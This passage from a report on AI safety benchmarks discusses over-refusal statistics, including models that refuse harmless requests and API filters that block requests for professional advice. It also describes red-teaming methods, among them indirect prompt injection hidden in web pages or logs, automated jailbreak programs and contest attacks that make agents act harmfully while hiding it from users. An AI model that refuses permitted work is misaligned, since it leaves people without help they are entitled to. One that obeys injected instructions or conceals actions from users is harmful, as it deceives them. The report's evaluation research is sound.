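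For 19 of the 26 models, some other model is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Choosing among the remaining seven, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, depends on how many extra refusals a buyer would accept for a lower risk score. Scale ranks the models on its leaderboard by risk alone.

The over-refusal scores are also clustered, with all but three models below 6%, and a single refusal changes a score by 0.2 points. Many of the twins are plain historical or educational questions, so they can identify a very overcautious model but do little to help rank the rest.

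FORTRESS gives better evidence of a difference between developers than the tests described so far. Every Google model in the table has a higher risk score than every Anthropic model. The analysis of variance used earlier for HarmBench, applied to the four companies with several entries, gives a ratio of 5.4, above the 3.1 needed for significance at the 5% level. Leaving out the thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, so that each model counts once, lowers the ratio to 4.0, which is still significant. Caution isn't a sufficient explanation for the difference. Claude Opus 4 with thinking refused 1.7% of the harmless requests, close to the 1.2% and 1.4% of the two Gemini 2.5 Pro versions, but its risk score is 26 and theirs are 60 and 66.

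OpenAI's models vary too much for such a summary, with its o-series reasoning models scoring between 17 and 31 on risk and its GPT models between 50 and 63. Scores also vary by subject. Claude Opus 4 scores 15 on weapons and explosives but 44 on crime and fraud, and it ranks ninth overall but fourth on weapons. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), an English–Korean successor, found that writing prompts in Korean changes models' behavior, and that the effect of also moving the prompts to a Korean setting varies considerably between models.

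### The private half and newer models

All the scores in the table come from the 500 public attacks. Knight and colleagues said they would release results on the private set later, and Scale AI says its *Fortress* leaderboard now uses both sets. All 26 models have lower risk scores on the leaderboard than in the paper, by between 0.7 and 5.5 points. Their order is the same except that two neighboring pairs have swapped places.

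If the leaderboard averages all 1,010 attacks, the private ones have a mean risk score of about 37, compared with 42 for the public ones. The private attacks may be easier for models to resist, or Scale may have changed something in the judging. Training on the public prompts would have had the opposite effect, and Scale tested these models before it released those prompts.

It is unclear which prompts the leaderboard scores cover. In a caption on a version last updated in September 2025, Scale AI said they covered only the public set. The numbers are also inconsistent. With 500 harmless requests, over-refusal can change only in steps of 0.2 points, but the leaderboard has values such as 0.49 and 7.42, which fit about 1,010 requests. The ± values on the risk scores fit a smaller set. On 1,010 prompts, an ordinary 95% interval cannot be wider than ±3.1 points, but several of the leaderboard's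 are around ±3.5. Scale AI doesn't define the ± values, although its *Leaderboards* overview labels the intervals on some of its other tests as 95% confidence.

The intervals as published separate 255 of the 325 pairs among the 26 models, or 78%, compared with 32% on the 2024 leaderboard. Part of the gain comes from a much wider mix of models, since the 2024 leaderboard had no equivalent of DeepSeek R1.

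The newer entries are closer together. By September 2026 the leaderboard had 57 entries. Among the ten with the lowest risk, only 11 of the 45 pairs could be told apart, and each of those pairs included one of the two lowest-risk entries. Two models from 2026, Meta's Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking, scored 20.2 and 20.5, well within each other's intervals. In October the lowest score was 5.78 ± 1.26. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, still had the fifth-lowest risk score in September, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a better model. The leaderboard's table of over-refusal scores covers only the original 26 entries, so there is no way to tell whether the newer models achieved low risk by refusing more.

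The public prompts have been available since June 2025, so comparing a newer model's scores on the public and private prompts could show whether it was tuned to the public ones, as with AILuminate's two halves. But Scale publishes only one risk score per model.

According to Scale AI's *Leaderboards* page, a model can appear on a leaderboard only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. Scale can't be applying this rule strictly to FORTRESS, because its leaderboard lists Anthropic models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. Each new test is another chance for the private prompts to leak.

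Outsiders can rerun the public half, since Scale released the attacks, their twins and the scoring questions. Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS* provides open-source code to do this. Outsiders would also need the same versions of the three judge models to reproduce the published scores exactly.

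## Items collected by attacking a particular model

Scale's red-teamers wrote the FORTRESS attacks by revising each prompt until a model failed. Language-understanding researchers had already used this method, called adversarial collection, to make tests that would saturate more slowly. People write items against a chosen model, and the items it gets wrong become the test. These items are hard, but they are hardest for the chosen model, so they can distort a ranking of models.

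### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the method for natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and a further sentence and decides whether the passage makes the sentence true, makes it false or leaves the matter open. Crowdworkers received a passage and a target answer, and tried to write a sentence that fitted the answer but that the model would get wrong. They saw the model's prediction at once and could try again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked the label of each item the model got wrong, and only confirmed errors went into the test sets.

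After each round, the team trained a stronger model, partly on the new items, which crowdworkers then attacked. The first target was BERT, a language model from 2018, and the later ones were versions of its successor RoBERTa.

| Round | Target | Confirmed errors (% of items written) | Target's accuracy on the round's test (%) | Accuracy of a RoBERTa trained on all three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
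| 1 | BERT | 18.3 | 0.0 | 73.8 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 8.1 | 19.3 | 48.9 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training data | 8.6 | 20.4 | 44.4 |

Guessing would score 33%. The three targets scored between 86% and 91% on MNLI, a standard test of the same skill. In the second and third rounds, each attempt went to one of several copies of RoBERTa, picked at random, which is why the target didn't fail every item. The average time per confirmed error rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second, then fell to 284 in the third, which used more varied passages.

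Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the procedure into a public web platform with four tasks: language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. For a fourth round of language inference, they targeted two models with different architectures. They put the cost of an Adversarial NLI item at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 and $0.64 in two earlier datasets. They expected costs to rise as models became harder to fool, but thought the tests might also last longer.

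### Why the attacked model looks worse

Suppose that red-teamers write 1,000 prompts, and that models A and B are equally safe. Each model responds harmfully to 100 of the prompts, and 50 of those are the same for both. If the red-teamers attacked only A, they would keep the 100 prompts that A failed. The attack success rate on this test would be 100% for A and 50% for B. If they attacked only B, the rates would be reversed. A close relative of A, such as an earlier version, would probably share more than half of A's failures, so it would also look less safe than B.

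Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same two ordinary datasets, and each model did worse than the other on the round of items written against it. RoBERTa did better on MNLI, by 90.8% to 86.7%. On the first round, written against BERT, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT zero. But on the third round, written against RoBERTa, BERT led by 28.8% to 22.1%, a gap of about 3.8 standard errors. XLNet, which nobody had attacked, also benefited from not being the target. After training on all the data, it trailed RoBERTa on the ordinary tests and the first round but led on the second and third, although neither lead is statistically significant by itself.

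In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models to study the problem, mostly with an automatic filter instead of human attackers. Taking each model in turn as the adversary, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the items, removed the items these classifiers usually got right, and scored all 18 models on the rest. They repeated this on four existing tests.

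Filtering with a stronger adversary generally made the test harder for every model. On MNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the ranking depended on the adversary. A model typically fell several places when the adversary came from the same pretrained model. None rose, and the only ones that didn't fall were already at the bottom. Some of the changes in rank were probably chance, because on two of the tests the strongest filters left all the scores in a narrow range, where a few items could change a model's rank.

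The filters also favored items on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer, and stronger adversaries increased this effect. A safety test built this way could rank models by how they respond to requests where people disagree about whether a model should refuse.

Phang and colleagues have less evidence on items written by people. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the Adversarial NLI rounds that targeted it, but stronger models tended to do better than weaker ones. Human attackers had targeted only two of the 18 models, and the team drew no firm conclusion from those two.

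### Remedies

One remedy is to attack several models. If the red-teamers in the example attack both A and B and pool the failures, the test has 150 prompts. Each model fails 100 of them, or 67%, so the two are tied again. But a model C that is equally safe and that nobody attacked can still look safer than both. If C shares 50 failures with A and 50 with B, including 25 that all three share, it fails only 75 of the 150 prompts. Kiela and colleagues recommend using many architectures as targets but concede that no choice of targets can account for models that don't exist yet. Scale AI avoided the problem for most of its 2024 prompts by having people write them without a target, though those attacks rarely succeeded.

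Another remedy is to leave out the items found on the model being scored. A then fails 50 of the 100 prompts found on B, B fails 50 of the 100 found on A, and C fails 50 of each, so all three have a failure rate of 50%. But A and B no longer answer the same prompts. Attacks that work on a very safe model also tend to work on most others, so leaving them out of the safest model's test can make it easier than its rivals' tests. Comparing two models only on items found on other models avoids this problem and allows a paired test. This requires attacking enough other models, and it works best if the evaluator also leaves out items found on close relatives of either model.

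Mixing in ordinary prompts dilutes the bias without removing it. Suppose a test combines the 100 prompts found by attacking A with 900 new, unselected prompts, and each model fails 10% of the new ones. A then fails 19% of the whole test and B fails 14%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 5, but with 1,000 prompts a 5-point gap is still 3 standard errors. Reporting the two parts separately would be better, because it would show that the models tie on the ordinary prompts. Kiela and colleagues favor a mixture because it covers both average and worst-case behavior. For leading models, however, adding ordinary prompts brings back the clustered scores that adversarial collection was supposed to fix.

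### What repeated rounds can achieve

Kiela and colleagues hoped that repeated attacks would keep producing better models. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) tested this mathematically. In its main setup, developers in each round train a model whose error rate on the current data is at most ε. Attackers then find all kinds of items the model gets wrong and add them to the data for the next round. The final answer to each item is a majority vote among the models from all rounds.

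Three rounds are enough to reduce the error of this vote to the order of ε², as long as the starting data resemble the real task. If ε is 10%, the error is roughly 1%, up to a constant factor. The error falls because each model is trained on its predecessors' errors, so two models seldom make the same mistake, and a vote of three is wrong only when at least two of them are.

Further rounds may not lower the error. Shirali and colleagues construct cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow, because newer models lose what earlier ones learned. In simulations on an image test and a language-inference test, the error also leveled off above zero, although a perfect solution existed. A more complicated design, which nests three series of three rounds, lowers the error to the order of ε³ but requires nine rounds of attacks.

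The theorems concern models trained on the collected items, so they don't settle whether more rounds would make a ranking fairer. Another of the paper's results is more relevant to testing. If people give random labels to more than a fraction ε of the items, those items soon make up a large proportion of the collected data, because no model can reliably get them right. This agrees with Phang and colleagues' finding about contested items, and is a reason to have people confirm each failure before it becomes an item in a safety test.

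### The 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has used adversarial collection for safety on a much larger scale. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, it ran a public contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which people attacked AI agents, which are models that can act through tools. The tools in the contest, such as a medical database and a shopping site, were simulated. Some attackers wrote to the agent directly. Others used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a log file.

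According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. The models' names were hidden. Automated judges scored the attempts, and attackers could appeal the judges' decisions to human experts. Prizes totaled $171,800.

Attacks succeeded against every model in every scenario, so the contest could rank the models only by how often attacks succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) published each model's number of successful attacks divided by its number of chats, but withheld the names of seven models at their developers' request.

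| Developer | Model | Successful attacks (% of chats) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 1.47 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.61 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.85 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2.41 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.44 |
| OpenAI | o3 (added late) | 2.50 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 2.56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 2.58 |
| Cohere | Command R | 3.72 |
| xAI | Grok 2 | 4.15 |
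| OpenAI | o3-mini | 4.23 |
| OpenAI | o3-mini (high) | 4.75 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 5.89 |
| Mistral | Pixtral Large | 6.23 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 6.49 |

The seven anonymous models have rates between 2.99% and 4.64%. Treating every chat as an independent trial gives a separability of 90%, or 208 of the 231 pairs of models. That figure is too high, because one person's attempts resemble each other and attackers reuse what works. The rates also depend on how people spent their time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received 119,000 chats and Llama 3.1 405B only 57,000, perhaps because attackers moved on once they had broken a model.

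Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each have at least two named models. An analysis of variance across these three companies, counting each model once and excluding the thinking and high-effort versions, gives an F ratio of about 28, above the 4.7 needed for significance. Most of that comes from Meta's high rates. The Anthropic and OpenAI averages differ by 1.8 standard errors, less than the 2.4 needed for significance with so few models. Any wider comparison is weaker because seven models are anonymous, and no Google or Amazon model is named, although both companies had models in the contest.

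Larger or more capable models were not reliably more robust. GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and scores higher on capability tests, but attacks succeeded slightly more often against it. Overall, more capable models showed only a weak tendency to resist attacks better. Extra reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but had no effect on o3-mini.

### A private benchmark drawn from the attacks

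The organizers then built a fixed test, the Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART). They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge model and sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario. This gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so all 22 models must have contributed almost equally. Attacks collected against any one model make up at most 4.7% of the set and can raise that model's attack success rate by no more than 4.7 points. Attacks collected against other models from the same developer are a bigger concern, because such models had similar weaknesses and OpenAI's six models could have supplied up to 28% of the attacks.

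ART separates models only if each gets few attacks per scenario. With one attack, the 19 models tested failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most failed in close to 100%, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou of Gray Swan says that, overall, 15% to 50% of attacks found on one model also work on another. Attacks found on the more robust models transferred best.

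### The 2026 successor

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second contest, which Gray Swan ran with the UK institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. This time, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any sign of it in its reply to the user. After removing duplicates, the team counted about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

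The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike in 2025, the models also differed in the number of scenarios in which they broke. Claude Opus 4.5 broke in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 broke in every scenario they faced. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise concludes that the models "differed sharply".

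Each participant saw the models under random names in a different order, which reduced the bias toward particular targets. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable during the contest. But a few skilled people had a large influence. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Conditions also varied between models. Three could not process images and skipped the computer-use scenarios, which were Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakest area, and only three models ran with thinking on.

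Capability was again only weakly linked to attack success. Across models, the correlation between scores on a science exam and attack success rates was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% of the time on Kimi.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Claude Opus 4.5 still had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer had the highest, with 45% compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. The ranking therefore depends partly on whether people develop new attacks for each model or an evaluator runs the same attacks on all of them.

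The sample came from successful attacks, so it contains few that work on the most robust models. Only 44 were found on Claude Opus 4.5, where an even share would have been 206. Those 44 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A set with equal numbers of attacks from each model would be harder for the robust models and would probably narrow the gaps between models.

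The team included attacks found on a model when scoring that same model. At least half of the attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on it again, accounting for about a third of all successes against it. Without them, its rate would be 1.7% or less. For Gemini, this bias matters less than the improvement between versions. At most nine attacks per scenario were found on Gemini 2.5 Pro, or no more than 369 in total. Even if all of them had worked again, its rate on the other attacks would be about 36%, far above the 16% for Gemini 3 Pro, which nobody attacked in the contest.

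These results are fairly good evidence that Anthropic's models resist this kind of attack unusually well. An Anthropic model had the lowest rate in both contests, and the three Anthropic models in the second had rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3%. Google, xAI and several other developers had only one model each in the second contest, and the difference between the two Gemini versions shows how poorly one model can represent a company. The organizers are also not fully independent of the developers, since employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

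### What outsiders can rerun

Nobody can exactly repeat a contest, because attackers learn and developers withdraw models. Outsiders also can't repeat ART's published results without the attacks. The 2025 paper is inconsistent about access, saying in one place that the test cases will be released alongside a private leaderboard and in another that ART itself will remain private. Gray Swan said that the developers sponsoring the contest, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would get the full set of attacks. If these developers' later models do better on ART, the developers may have trained them on those attacks, which developers without the data couldn't do.

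For the 2026 contest, the organizers have published the scenarios and scoring software, so anyone can test a model with their own attacks. They keep most of the original attacks private and offer to run the full set on request. The UK and US institutes have all the data, and the participating developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. The public can download 95 attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, but the organizers chose ones that had failed on every closed model in the contest, so they can't be used to tell those models apart.

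## Test sets that are regenerated

A contest like Gray Swan's needs hundreds or thousands of attackers, and its prompts become less useful once developers have trained on them. Programs can write attacks much more cheaply, so an evaluator can use them to replace a test whenever it leaks or becomes too easy. If the test is used to compare models, its replacement should still separate them and rank them in roughly the same order.

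### How Jailbreak Distillation builds a test

Zhang and colleagues' method, Jailbreak Distillation, starts from 200 harmful goals in HarmBench. They ran published attack programs, which rewrite a request to get past a model's safeguards, on four small open models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. Four of the programs produce single messages and four produce scripted conversations. The team pooled the prompts of each kind and picked 500 from each pool.

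Every model under test then receives the same 500 prompts. Attacking each model separately would give each one different prompts, and small changes in an attack's settings can greatly change how often it succeeds. Separate attacks would also take more computation, because the attack programs would have to run again for every new model.

The simplest way to pick the 500 prompts is at random. The team's other rules use the results on the four small models, assuming that a prompt that works on several of them will work on other models too. One of these rules, choosing by success, ranks the prompts by how many of the four models they break and takes the top 500. It is meant to maximize the attack success rate, regardless of which goals the prompts serve. In the single-message test, it left 45 of the 200 goals without a prompt.

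Balancing by goal goes through the goals in turn. For each goal, it adds the prompt that breaks the most models that earlier prompts for that goal have not broken. It can therefore choose a prompt that works only on one unbroken model over a prompt that works on three models already broken. The rule covers every goal, which should help separate models with weaknesses in different areas. A combined rule takes the most successful prompt for each goal, then fills the other 300 places with the most successful remaining prompts, regardless of goal.

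Zhang and colleagues then tried the sets on ten other models, including GPT-4o and o1. Effectiveness is the average attack success rate over the ten. These are the results for single messages:

| Test set | Effectiveness (%) | Separability (%) | Pairs separated (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 18.4 | 75.6 | 34 |
| HarmBench with known jailbreak text added | 27.4 | 75.6 | 34 |
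| Prompts from one attack program (three programs) | 48.6–52.4 | 86.7–88.9 | 39–40 |
| Random draw from the pool | 53.1 | 86.7 | 39 |
| WildJailbreaks, an existing public set | 63.2 | 86.7 | 39 |
| Prompts from the fourth attack program | 69.9 | 77.8 | 35 |
| Balanced by goal | 73.3 | 84.4 | 38 |
| Combined rule | 80.3 | 75.6 | 34 |
| Chosen by success | 81.8 | 71.1 | 32 |

### Why harder prompts can separate fewer models

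The most effective set separated the fewest pairs of models. HarmBench's plain requests succeeded less than a quarter as often but separated two more pairs. Balancing by goal instead of choosing by success lowered effectiveness by 8.5 points and separated six more pairs. Each pair adds 2.2 points of separability, so differences of one or two pairs between rows mean little.

Sets of medium difficulty separated the most pairs. Those with an effectiveness between 48% and 64% each separated 39 or 40. The random draw was one of these sets, and it did slightly better than any of the team's selection rules. This fits the Rasch model and related statistical models, in which an item is most informative when an AI model passes it half the time. An auditor model that is too strong for its targets can bunch scores at the unsafe end, as the most effective prompts did here.

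Even the count of 32 separated pairs overstates how well the set chosen by success tells models apart, because nine of those pairs involve one unusual model among the ten. That model is a version of Llama 3 8B that Gray Swan trained to break off harmful answers. Its attack success rate was 7%, while the other nine models averaged about 90%. Among the 36 pairs that don't include it, the test separated only 23, or 64%.

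The trade-off did not appear in the scripted conversations, where the combined rule had both the highest effectiveness (78.1%) and the highest separability (80.0%). Balancing by goal had the lowest separability, 62.2%, compared with 68.9% for a random draw. Covering every goal evenly therefore does not reliably separate models.

Harder prompts improved separation in a later study, *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026). *SSP-Bench* used a language model to write new harmful requests based on a database of real AI incidents, then selected items partly for difficulty but mainly for disagreement between models, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass an item. When items were drawn at random from the candidates, 85% of model pairs differed by more than one percentage point. Selecting only the hardest candidates raised this to 93%, and using both criteria raised it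 to 94%.

The two results are consistent. Harder prompts moved scores toward the middle for the 14 models in Deniz and colleagues' main table, which still gave safe responses 82% of the time on average, but away from it for Zhang and colleagues, because their pool already succeeded 53% of the time. An evaluator who wants to separate models should aim for prompts that about half of them fail, which requires knowing roughly how safe the models are before building the test.

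### Does a new set give the same ranking?

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how far two rankings agree. Take every pair of models and count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, C, and the pairs that they put in opposite orders, D. Without ties,

τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Zhang and colleagues made a second set of 500 prompts, chosen by success, that shared none with the first. The two sets ranked the ten models similarly, with a τ of 0.822: 41 pairs of models kept their order and four reversed. Doubling the first set to 1,000 prompts reversed one pair.

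Four reversals are not many for this test, because 13 pairs of models had overlapping confidence intervals on the first set and their order was already uncertain. If the reversals were among those 13 pairs, the new prompts did not overturn any ranking that the first set had established.

However, the second set used the same goals, small models and attack programs as the first. The experiment doesn't cover the case that makes regeneration necessary, where a developer has trained on the old edition. That developer would have seen the goals as well as the prompts, and HarmBench's goals are public anyway.

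Deniz and colleagues ran their whole pipeline three times with different random choices, and the safety rankings had an average τ of about 0.93. Their ranking was practically unrelated to that of aiXamine, an existing collection of fixed tests (τ = −0.016). This was mostly because aiXamine's average combined seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests with two tests of whether its text contains harmful language. When they used only the seven refusal tests, τ rose to 0.670.

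*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) rewrote the prompts of a 2024 test whose risk categories come from laws and company policies. The same judge scored 14 models on the old and new prompts. Two models had perfect scores on both sets. Among the other twelve, 15 of the 66 pairs changed order (Kendall's τ = 0.55). Kimi K2 fell from second to seventh of the twelve as its score dropped from 0.81 to 0.62. That drop is too large to be chance, because with 670 English prompts, sampling error should rarely move a score by more than 0.04.

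So rankings stayed fairly stable when a team reran its own pipeline, but changed much more when a new pipeline replaced an old test. If a model ranks lower in a new edition, a buyer can't tell from the ranking alone whether the developer had tuned the model to the old prompts or the new prompts test something slightly different.

### Do small, old models still produce useful prompts?

The previous section's concern about unfairness to the attacked model also applies here, because three of the four development models come from Meta and Google. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by rebuilding the test without each family in turn. Without the two Llama models, the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 70B went from 93.8% to 93.6%. Without Gemma 2 9B, the rate for Gemma 2 27B fell from 90.2% to 88.6%, and the model moved up one place in the ranking. These small changes are reassuring, but rates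 this high leave little room for a bias to show.

A bigger concern is that attacks effective against old 7- to 9-billion-parameter models may not tell the leading models of 2026 apart. Zhang and colleagues found attack success rates above 60% for all 13 models in a wider trial, including o1, but those models date from 2025 or earlier. In the second Gray Swan contest, none of the attacks found on the fairly weak Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test set chosen for success on weak models could therefore give today's most robust models all nearly perfect scores.

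Deniz and colleagues tested how much the choice of guiding models matters. Three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters answered prompts as the pipeline wrote them, and the pipeline used the results to choose what to target next. The team then repeated this with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash instead. The newer models refused 76.8% of the prompts and the small ones 58.6%. Yet the two finished tests ranked models almost identically (τ = 0.928), and the share of model pairs scoring more than a point apart differed by only 0.7 percentage points.

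In both versions, a second group of older open models made the final selection, so the experiment doesn't test what newer models would have added at that stage. The results do show that a pipeline guided entirely by old models can spread out the scores of newer ones. If each score is treated as a pass rate on the test's 1,768 prompts, 82 of the 91 pairs among the 14 models have intervals that do not overlap, a separability of 90%.

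The table lists GPT-5 mini as GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 as Claude-4.5, and the Gemini 3 Flash preview as Gemini 3, which makes the models look stronger than they are. Even among these models, the top scores were close, with GPT-120B at 99.4%, Claude 3.5 Haiku at 99.3% and Qwen 3.5 27B at 99.1%. The judge, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, seems to be closely related to the top model, but a second judge from Meta gave nearly the same ranking.

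The three safest models also refused harmless requests most often in a companion test. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 32%, Qwen 16% and GPT-120B 13%. Their lead in safety is probably due partly to general caution, as with the older Claude models on FORTRESS. Zhang and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

The scores also do not separate developers. OpenAI's three models range from 68.0% to 99.4% and Google's four from 55.5% to 93.8%, while Anthropic's two score 93.2% and 99.3%. Models from the same company differ as much as the companies do, and the analysis of variance used for the earlier tests gives a ratio of 0.9, far below the 5.1 needed for significance.

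Using a stronger model to write prompts does not guarantee that a test will separate the top models. Naphade and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini to write prompts and the larger GPT-5.4 to criticize them. Twelve of the fourteen models tested scored between 0.17 (Mistral Large) and 0.89 (Claude Haiku 4.5). The other two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both scored a perfect 1.00 because moderation filters on the developers' APIs blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filters even blocked requests for professional advice that most of the other models answered. They might also block many harmless requests, but the team did not measure this.

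No company can withdraw old open models, so outsiders can rebuild much of a test like Zhang and colleagues'. They cannot rebuild all of it, because some of the attack programs used GPT-4 or GPT-4o to write prompts.

### Prompts written for each model's level

No single set of prompts can be moderately difficult for both a very safe and a very unsafe model. Some exams for people solve this problem by giving harder questions after right answers and easier ones after mistakes, so that each answer reveals more about the test-taker's level.

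An ordinary adaptive exam picks its questions from a stored pool, which can leak or become too easy. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Raising the Bar*, replaced the pool with a model that writes new items. Their method, GETA, covers social bias, ethics and toxic language. They collected 15,000 items from 12 existing datasets and had language models answer them. They used the answers to train a neural network to estimate each item's difficulty, how well it separates models, and each model's level. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to write items of a requested difficulty.

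A test begins with a few starter items, which give a first estimate of the model's level. The generator then writes 100 items with that level as their target difficulty. All the models in the study answer every new item, and their answers are used to measure its actual difficulty. The ten items closest to the target are used to update the estimate, and the cycle runs ten times. Items that miss the target difficulty by more than half a unit become training data for the generator. Over time, the generator can learn to write items harder than any in the original data.

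Jiang and colleagues tried GETA on eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Llama 2. The results could differ sharply from those of a fixed test. On social bias, GPT-4 ranked first and Llama 2 7B last on the fixed items, but with GETA Llama 2 7B ranked first and GPT-4 fifth.

To decide which method to trust, the team correlated each method's scores with public safety leaderboards, with unseen items like the original ones, and with items from different sources. GETA's scores generally had the highest correlations, but correlations across eight models are imprecise. The team also rescaled each method's scores so that the best model got 1 and the worst got 0, which makes the order clear but hides how far apart the models are.

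Little of GETA's advantage comes from writing new items. On a validity scale from 0 to 1, the full method averaged 0.875, compared with 0.859 with a stored pool in place of the generator and 0.868 with the generator kept but not retrained during the test. Replacing the statistical estimation method cut the average to 0.488. On items from different sources, the stored-pool version scored higher than the full one (0.834 against 0.793). However, none of the tested models was close to a perfect score on everything, and a stored pool might do worse with stronger models.

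The generator can also write bad items. One item in the paper asks which virtue or vice a boy shows by staying home from a dance. GPT-3.5 answered "introversion", which is neither, and its estimated level went up. An item can be difficult because the request is subtle or because it has no clear answer, and the two look the same in estimates based on models' responses. Phang and colleagues' filters had the same problem with disputed items.

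GETA scores different models on different items, so comparing two models depends on the statistical model being right. A paired test is not possible because the models do not share a list of prompts. The code is public, but a new run would generate new items, and the estimated difficulties would depend on which models took part. Outsiders could check whether they get a similar ranking but could not reproduce a particular score.

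### Comparing editions

*The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of AI safety evaluation, found that most safety tests remain unchanged after release. No safety test from 2025 or 2026 appears to replace its items on a fixed schedule. Naphade and colleagues designed their pipeline to run regularly but set no dates, and MLCommons has named the next version of its jailbreak benchmark, 1.1, as a goal. Tests of mathematics or coding are easier to refresh because a program can check the answers to new questions.

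Scores from a new edition can mislead anyone who compares them with the old ones. In version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, attacks lowered the share of acceptable responses by 19.8 percentage points on average. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), published in October, the drop was only 7.57 points, with attacks raising the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. Chatbots may have become more resistant, but the smaller drop could also reflect MLCommons' new way of selecting attacks or the choice of chatbots tested. Version 1.1 will have an improved evaluator, which could change the scores again even for the same chatbots.

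The simplest remedy is to run the same models on both editions. Naphade and colleagues did this, and the average score on English prompts fell by 0.06. Since the models and judge were the same, the new prompts must be harder. But adding 0.06 to every new score would be a poor correction, because individual models' changes ranged from a gain of 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B to a loss of 0.20 for DeepSeek V3.2.

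*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models in this way to put separate groups of items on one scale. This is easier with models than with people, who can rarely answer every question in a large collection. The method fails if a developer withdraws a linking model, so these models should have downloadable weights. AILuminate has a similar reference system, but MLCommons replaces it as small open models improve, so it doesn't provide a fixed scale.

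### Anchor items

If the old models are gone, the owner can instead keep some of the old items as anchors. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends anchors because equal scores on different items can represent different levels of ability. Its example is Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models. Overall scores from the first and second versions are not comparable, but the two versions share some tasks, which could have served as anchors.

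Suppose a safety test has 400 items, and the 2026 edition keeps 100 of them as anchors and replaces the rest. Model A took the 2025 edition and model B took the 2026 edition:

| | Anchors (100 items) | Other items (300) | Whole edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 2025 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B, 2026 | 85% | 65% | 70% |

B's overall score is 10 points lower, but B did better on the anchors, the items that both models answered. We can use the Rasch model to estimate what A would have scored in 2026. If we assume for simplicity that items within each group are equally difficult, a pass rate p corresponds to a distance of ln(p/(1 − p)) between a model's level and the items' difficulty. For A on the anchors, this distance is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. For B it is 1.73, so B's level is 0.35 units higher.

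B's distance from the new items is ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, so they are 1.12 units harder than the anchors. A's distance from the new items should therefore be 1.39 − 1.12 = 0.27, a pass rate of about 57%. Including its 80% on the anchors, A would have scored about 63% on the 2026 edition, compared with B's 70%.

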